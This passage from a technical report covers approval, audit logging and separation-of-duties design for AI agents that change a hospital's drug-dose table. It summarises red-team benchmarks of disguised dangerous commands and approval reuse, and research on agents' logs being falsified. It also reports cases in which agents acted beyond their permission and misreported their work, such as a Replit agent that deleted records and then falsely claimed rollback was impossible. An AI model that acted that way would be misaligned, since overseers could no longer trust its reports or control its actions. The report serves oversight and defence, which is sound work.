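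Their system keeps the original approval reserved while the outcome is unknown. It allows a replacement only after the outside service confirms that the first request had no effect and blocks it from taking effect later. If the service can't guarantee both, the approval stays reserved until somebody finds out what happened.

Tong and colleagues tried this in the test mode of Stripe, a payments company. All 210 trials turned out as predicted, with one payment record wherever there should have been one. In 30 further trials, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The cancellation won every time, so those trials don't show how the system handles a confirmation that wins. The software is a prototype, and the guarantee covers only services that can block a late request, which many services can't do.

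Exact approvals can also keep agents from completing legitimate tasks. In tests, the strictest version of the system, which held agents to an exact list of actions, reduced their success rate on such tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. An agent doing open-ended work often can't list its actions beforehand. The hospital mostly avoids this problem because its agent finishes the draft before anyone approves it.

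The hospital can handle its own retries with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and act only once. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the digest of the approval record. The pump server would then apply P-0319 once, however many times the request arrived.

### Undoing an approved change

Undoing P-0319 means retiring the new limit, which creates version 9 of the row. Because this changes governed data, it needs its own proposal and approval. The original approval can't be reused to put the limit back afterwards.

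The previous state isn't always safer, so not just anyone should be able to restore it quickly. Retiring this limit would let patients with liver disease receive up to 4,000 mg a day again. The sample tier rule puts any removal of a limit in the high tier, and it should also apply when the removal restores an earlier state.

For low-tier changes, the approver could approve the undo step together with the change. The undo approval should be just as narrow, specifying which version the step reverses and expiring within, say, a day.

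An agent's claim about whether a change can be undone should be checked against the database. After erasing the SaaStr records, the Replit agent wrote that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked. UT Austin recommends a receipt for every change, listing the planned rollback and the observed effects, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account.

### Emergency access with later review

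The hospital has already decided that one on-call pharmacist may reduce a dangerous limit alone. Hospitals call this "break-glass" access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes the usual safeguards: the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

These safeguards are weak if people use the emergency route every day. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital's patient-record system and found that staff used the exception route too often for it to be exceptional. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, which is too many emergencies for anyone to review properly.

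Those studies concern reading records, but hospitals have a similar problem with the cabinets that dispense medicines. According to *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, nurses often override them in non-urgent cases, which bypasses the pharmacist's check. The reasons include queues, late prescriptions and confusion about which overrides the rules allow. Fixing these problems would probably help more than adding another on-screen warning.

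At the hospital, an emergency change should therefore still go through the commit service. The on-call pharmacist signs the exact change with a stronger login than usual, and the validator still runs, since it takes seconds. The emergency route removes only the second signature and the wait for a full impact report. Under the guarded-commit design, this route would be a separate path with its own type of approval, so an emergency signature couldn't authorise an ordinary change or a dose increase.

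When an emergency change lowers a limit in a dose table, the lower limit should stay in force while the system sends increasingly urgent reminders for a colleague to confirm it. If the change expired automatically without confirmation, a reviewer's illness could bring back a dangerous limit. The pharmacy should also count its emergency changes and speed up the normal route if there are more than a few each month.

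### What these designs take for granted

These designs all trust the program that writes the change, the systems that supply its facts and the store that holds the approvals. An attacker who controls the commit service can write any dose. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that the rules work as intended, but the proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Python services that implement it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design assumes one decision-maker for each approval, so the hospital would have to extend it for changes that need two signatures.

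The policy has to list every fact that matters. If the pharmacy forgot to include the label's version among the premises, the commit service would apply a limit from a superseded label, and every check would pass. Even a complete policy can't correct a bad decision. If both pharmacists had overlooked the condition about liver disease, the service would have written 3,000 mg for all patients, exactly as approved.

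The commit service must also be the only way to change the data. Tong and colleagues require an inventory of every credential, process and network route that could make a protected change, and somebody has to update it whenever one of these changes. Their software checked all 39 items on its inventory but can't find a route that the inventory omits. At the hospital, likely omissions include the database administrator's account, a nightly import, the software supplier's support login and the procedure for restoring backups. A forgotten token like the one at PocketOS would let an agent change the table without contacting the commit service.

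## Keeping the record and testing that the separation holds

A year after P-0319 enters the drug table, a doctor complains that the prescribing software blocked a prescription for a patient with liver disease. The hospital asks an outside assessor to find out how the limit got into the table. By then both pharmacists have left and the drafting agent runs on a newer model, so the assessor has to reconstruct the decision from the record.

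### What the record has to hold

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces an audit to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. One missing field can make a question unanswerable, however many other events are recorded. For example, if the record omitted who requested P-0319, the assessor couldn't tell whether the approver was independent.

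NIST's general list for audit records covers an event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. That would be enough to record a login but not a dose change.

| Part | What the record holds for P-0319 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The closed packet, the saved label and their digests |
| Agents | Each agent's identity, model version and instructions |
| Rules | Rule version 31, with the text of the rules and the validator's code |
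| Verdicts | The result of every check on P-0318 and P-0319, with its inputs |
| Impact report | The counts of 96 and 11 prescriptions, and the time of the copy behind them |
| Edits | Both proposals, the difference between them and the first pharmacist's reason |
| Approval | The second pharmacist's identity, role and signature, the digest of the exact change, and the times of issue and expiry |
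| Approver's view | What was on the screen, and the version of the program that displayed it |
| Commit result | Version 8 of the row and the time of writing |
| Later events | Any withdrawal, refused retry or undo |

The record should include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent's email fails a policy check, and the agent rewrites it and gets approval on the second try. If the log omits the failed check, the agent appears to have written just one compliant email. Without P-0318 and its failed retention check, P-0319 would likewise look like the agent's own correct work.

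A version number is useful only if the pharmacy keeps the version it refers to. The assessor needs last year's rules and program to rerun the validator's checks. NIST has a separate control for keeping old records readable, which may mean converting files to newer formats.

What the approver saw is easy to leave out of the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the version of the display program so that an auditor can reproduce the screen, but they note that replay can't recover evidence the reviewer saw elsewhere. If a phone call to the manufacturer influenced the second pharmacist, the record needs a note of the call.

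*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also proposes that developers log their agents' reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. These logs could help explain why the drafting agent dropped the condition about liver disease. The logged reasoning is still text from a model, so the assessor should treat it as a lead to follow up.

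The record doesn't need patients' names. NIST advises limiting personal information in audit records, and the impact report can identify the 11 prescriptions by number.

### Append-only storage and who may write to it

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Signatures also let outsiders verify entries without relying on the system that produced them. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a delay too short for a pharmacist to notice.

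Whoever controls a hash-chained log can still rewrite the whole chain without detection, unless somebody else holds a recent digest to compare it with. The hospital could send the latest digest to its external auditors every night.

A chain also can't reveal that an entry was never written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the records kept by the software that runs an agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. They made one such program falsify its record in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The program's hash chain passed verification all 28 times. A ledger kept outside the program and compared with its record in both directions exposed all 28 falsifications.

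In a harder test, they fixed the rules for comparison before the records existed. The outside ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Yet in all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the agent's own software wrote the records. Records can also have gaps without any dishonesty. When the coding tool SWE-agent ran with one model, its saved records lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

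The hospital's commit service is in the same position, because it writes both the dose and the log entry about the dose. The database can be the second writer, because it keeps its own log of every change to the table, whichever program made it. Each night, a program should match the two logs in both directions. A dose change with no entry from the commit service means something bypassed the service, perhaps the nightly import or a forgotten token. The check can reveal a route that the hospital's inventory missed.

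No agent should be able to write to either log. Approvers and database administrators can have read-only access, and the commit service can add entries but not alter them. Both logs should go to a separate system run by staff who can't change doses. NIST warns that privileged users who are subject to an audit may interfere with the audit records. NIST's optional controls include storage that can physically be written only once and a requirement that two people authorise any deletion.

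If the log is unavailable, the commit service should refuse ordinary changes and alert somebody. NIST leaves the response to each organisation and mentions overwriting the oldest records as one possibility, which would be a poor choice here. It also lists an alternate log for when the main one fails. The hospital should have one ready for emergency changes, so that staff can still correct a dangerous limit when a disk breaks.

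### Jing's benchmark

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how much a complete division of roles achieves. Jing's system stands between an agent and a computer's operating system and has four roles:

- The planner drafts actions.
- The policy gate allows an action, refuses it or asks for human approval.
- The executor rechecks the approval and carries out the action.
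- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log. Jing tested eight versions, from no protection to the full system, on 313 cases.

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 54 |
| Openly dangerous actions | 74 |
| Dangerous actions in disguise | 122 |
| Tampering with approved work or misusing approvals | 31 |
| Faults such as missing rules or an unwritable log | 32 |

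The main measure is effective attack success, the share of disguised dangerous actions that got through. It excludes five actions that could never have run, leaving 117. These are the results for five of the versions.

| Version | Effective attack success |
|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles, with a check of the file just before it runs | 30.8% |
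| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever the program does. In Jing's results, a sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past all four roles. For a drug table, the nearest equivalent is a database that rejects writes from an agent's account. This result is a good argument for setting those permissions before refining the policy rules.

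Checking the file again just before it ran raised the share of tampering and approval misuse that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but it made no difference for disguised actions. A hospital that tested only one type of attack could easily conclude that one of these protections was useless.

Whenever the gate asked for human approval, Jing counted the action as carried out, assuming the agent might approve its own request. The 7.7% is therefore an estimate of what happens without an effective human reviewer.

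The figure also comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real one, 66 gave a usable result and five of those (7.6%) had an effect. The totals are similar, but the simulation had predicted a different five commands. The evidence that the sandbox matters is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure. In a direct comparison of 88 commands, 45 that the real sandbox had blocked got through when it was removed, and none that it had let through were blocked.

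The full system refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it permitted fewer locations than the gate's rules did. The hospital could create the same problem if its validator accepted a type of change that the commit service's database account has no permission to make.

#### Models told only by prompt to seek approval

Jing also tested Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra without a gate. All three received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 of the cases five times.

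Based on each model's majority answer, the three models let through 53, 56 and 59 of the 59 disguised actions, respectively. Across all three, 78.1% of the usable answers on openly dangerous actions allowed them.

These figures probably overstate how often the models ignored the instruction, because asking for approval was again counted as going ahead. But GPT-6 Astra gave an outright go-ahead in 67.3% of its answers, and only a fifth of the cases were ordinary work. Even if it allowed every ordinary task, it must have given one in about 59% of its answers on the rest.

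The models were also inconsistent. Even at a setting meant to minimise variation, five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. One successful run with an agent is therefore weak evidence that it will seek approval next time.

#### Four defects that design review missed

Running the tests exposed four defects in Jing's own system. Design review had found none of them.

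| Defect | Why it was easy to miss | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| A coding error made the gate refuse every request of two kinds | The system looked strict | The requests worked |
| The log lost entries when several programs wrote at once | Tests that wrote one entry at a time found a complete log | No losses in the tests |
| An approval didn't cover the exact file that would run | The approval itself was genuine | None of seven altered files ran; two had deleted a decoy file before |
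| An approval worked more than once | Each use looked like an ordinary approval | The share of reuse attempts blocked rose from 77.8% to 100% |

The lost entries are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a log. With two programs writing at once, 9.66% of records disappeared, rising to 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing added a lock, which makes the programs take turns, and forced each entry onto the disk before writing the next. Losses fell to zero with up to eight programs, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, so a health check now has to count them.

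Jing designed, built and tested the system alone, on one Windows computer. The test cases are operating-system commands, and none involves judging whether a data change is correct. A system like this would treat the 3,000 mg draft as ordinary work. Jing also didn't test agents that collude. The percentages therefore don't predict results for a drug table, but a commit service could easily have the same kinds of defects.

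### A test plan for a governed data store

The hospital should run these tests on a copy of the whole system that has separate passwords. In one of Jing's runs, two test commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | Submits a correct proposal with a valid approval | One new row version and one matching entry in each log |
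| Self-approval | Has the requester, and then the editor, sign the proposal | The commit service refuses both and logs the names |
| Changed draft | Alters one digit after approval | The digests differ, so the service refuses and the new draft goes back to the validator |
| Reused approval | Sends an approved change twice | The service writes it once and refuses the second request |
| Revoked or expired approval | Withdraws one approval and lets another run out before the commit | The service refuses both |
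| Stale row | Approves two changes to version 7 of a row and submits both | The service applies the first and refuses the second |
| Missing rules | Makes the rule file unreadable | The validator gives no pass, the proposal waits and somebody gets an alert |
| Changed rules | Puts new rules into force after approval | The old approval no longer works, and validation starts again |
| Unavailable log | Disconnects the log just before the commit | The dose stays the same and somebody gets an alert |
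| Simultaneous changes | Submits eight approved changes to different rows at once | Eight new row versions, with eight entries in each log |
| Direct write | Tries to change a dose from each agent's and each approver's account | The database refuses every attempt |

The test of an ordinary change comes first because a system that refuses every change would pass most of the other tests. Jing's first defect was a smaller case of the same problem.

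The handling of revoked approvals needs testing even in well-known software. Santos-Grueiro found that when someone gives an approval during a pause, version 1.2.10 of LangGraph, a tool for building agent workflows, keeps it and does not expire or withdraw it.

The rule-change test follows *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), which presents a design for agents that decide whether two records describe the same thing. In that design, a new policy version requires a fresh evaluation, as new evidence or changed data would, and the system may not resubmit the old candidate.

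After each test, the tester should check the table and both logs, since an error message doesn't prove that nothing changed. The tester must also confirm that the fault happened. Jing's measured rate of failing closed once dropped from 87.5% to 81.2% because a software update had made one simulated fault harmless. Even at the correct rate of 87.5%, the system didn't fail closed in one case out of eight, which would be unacceptable for dose limits.

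The hospital should repeat the plan after any change to the code, rules, permissions or database. Tests of the commit service should give the same result every time, except those of simultaneous writes, which should be run several times because timing varies. A test that depends on what a model does needs many runs, and the report should state how many.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

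None of those tests can establish whether a pharmacist reads the label before signing. For that, the hospital can plant errors, which means mixing proposals with known mistakes into the ordinary queue:

1. Someone outside the review team writes proposals based on real mistakes, such as a dropped condition or a superseded label. Each must pass the validator, because a reviewer would never see it otherwise.
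2. A pharmacist who won't be tested confirms that the evidence packet is enough to expose the mistake.
3. A program registers each planted proposal's digest with the commit service, which will refuse it whatever the reviewer decides. If registration fails, the proposal stays out of the queue.
4. The reviewer works through the queue as usual.
5. The hospital tells the reviewer about each planted error soon after the decision.

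The second step prevents unfair tests. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players judged agents' commands. Its author agreed with complaints that several commands were ambiguous without more context. Missing such a command is weak evidence of inattention.

Suppose reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted errors, which is 65%. With so few errors, chance could have moved the result a long way. Jing uses the Wilson interval for small samples like this. For a share *p* of *n* errors, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

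[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of about 50% to 78%. If reviewers caught 32 of 40 planted errors in the next round, the improvement could still be luck. Measuring the catch rate to within about five percentage points would take roughly 350 planted errors.

The overall score can also hide a serious weakness. If ten of the 40 planted errors were dropped conditions, like the mistake in P-0318, and reviewers caught only three of them, the catch rate for that type would be 30%, with an interval of about 11% to 60%. The hospital should report each type of error separately and plant more of the dangerous types.

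It also needs to count false alarms. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, a panel of people judged whether agents' records had been altered. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. Without the 10% figure, nobody could tell how much of the 37% reflected general suspicion rather than detection. The hospital can use ordinary proposals as clean cases once a second pharmacist has confirmed they are correct.

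If planted errors are too common, reviewers will become more alert than usual and their score will overstate how well they normally perform. Planting 40 errors at one a day takes about eight working weeks. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command each.

A catch rate of 65% means about one error in three gets past a single reviewer. With a second reviewer, about 12% would get past both if their misses were independent, and more if they tended to overlook the same things. The hospital should use the results to change the workload, the screen or the number of signatures. Punishing individuals for a few misses would encourage staff to warn each other about planted proposals.

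### Warning signs between tests

Some signs that the separation is weakening appear in ordinary records. Most have an innocent explanation, so each needs checking before anyone draws a conclusion.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The drafts are good | The planted-error results |
| A reviewer signs high-tier changes within seconds | The reviewer read the packet earlier | How long the cited passage takes to read, and when the reviewer opened it |
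| Approvals bunch up at the end of a shift | Proposals arrive late in the day | The size of the queue and the catch rate at that hour |
| Two people always approve each other's requests | The team is small | A sample reviewed by someone else |
| The validator hasn't refused anything for weeks | The agent has improved | A proposal that is known to break a rule |
| Emergency changes or waivers increase | There was a run of urgent notices | Whether the normal route is too slow |
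| Standing approvals multiply | More of the work is routine | What each one allows and who still needs it |
| The two logs disagree | One entry arrived late | Every unmatched change |

Standing approvals deserve particular attention because people create them to avoid repeated requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. Among active users of the command-line version, 48% had rules that allowed any command or were nearly that broad. Each standing approval removes later decisions from the approval figures, so the remaining reviews can look healthy even as they cover less of what the agent does.

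### A checklist for an assessor

An assessor needs a claim that could turn out to be false, so "Our agent is safe" doesn't qualify. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) requires four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

The rule "A pharmacist approves every dose change" could be restated in testable form as "Every change to a dose limit in November 2026 had a live approval for that exact change, from a pharmacist who had neither requested nor edited it." The database's log lists the changes, and the approval store should hold a matching approval for each.

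Suppose the database shows 41 changes and the assessor finds 40 matching approvals. If the approval store is complete for the relevant period, the unmatched change contradicts the claim that every change was approved. If a day's approvals are missing, the assessor can't determine whether the claim is true, and the lost records are themselves a failure. To support the claim, the assessor needs a valid approval for each of the 41 changes and evidence that the database log is complete. Matching takes little enough work to do for every change.

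Reconstructing whole decisions takes longer, so the assessor can use a random sample. If the assessor finds no faults in 30 reconstructions, up to about one change in ten could still have a fault.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 at the earliest. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the article doesn't specify which records would be enough to settle a particular claim. A hospital could therefore have the required logs and still be unable to prove who approved a dose.

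The assessor should choose the samples and get each record directly from the staff who keep it.

| Ask for | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| The claim, the policy version and the period | The organisation can't say what evidence would contradict the claim |
| Every account, token and process that can write to the data | An agent can use one, or the database log shows a writer that isn't listed |
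| The database's log and the commit service's log for the same period | A change appears in only one of them, or part of a log is missing |
| A random sample of changes to reconstruct | The record doesn't show the evidence, rules, edits or approver |
| The approvals for those changes | An approval names no exact change, had expired, or came from the requester or an editor |
| A rerun of the validator on old proposals | The verdict differs, or the old rules no longer exist |
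| Proposals that people or programs refused | There are none on file, or the reasons are missing |
| The list of people who can edit the rules and risk tiers | It includes an agent, or one person can change a rule alone without later review |
| The list of people who can alter or delete log entries | It includes anyone who can change or approve a dose, or one person can delete entries alone |
| Dated results of the test plan, and a repeat of several tests | An unauthorised change went through, a valid one failed, or the results predate the current version |
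| Planted-error results, with counts | There is only a percentage, or nobody measured false alarms |
| Emergency changes, waivers and standing approvals | Nobody reviewed them afterwards, or staff use them for routine work |
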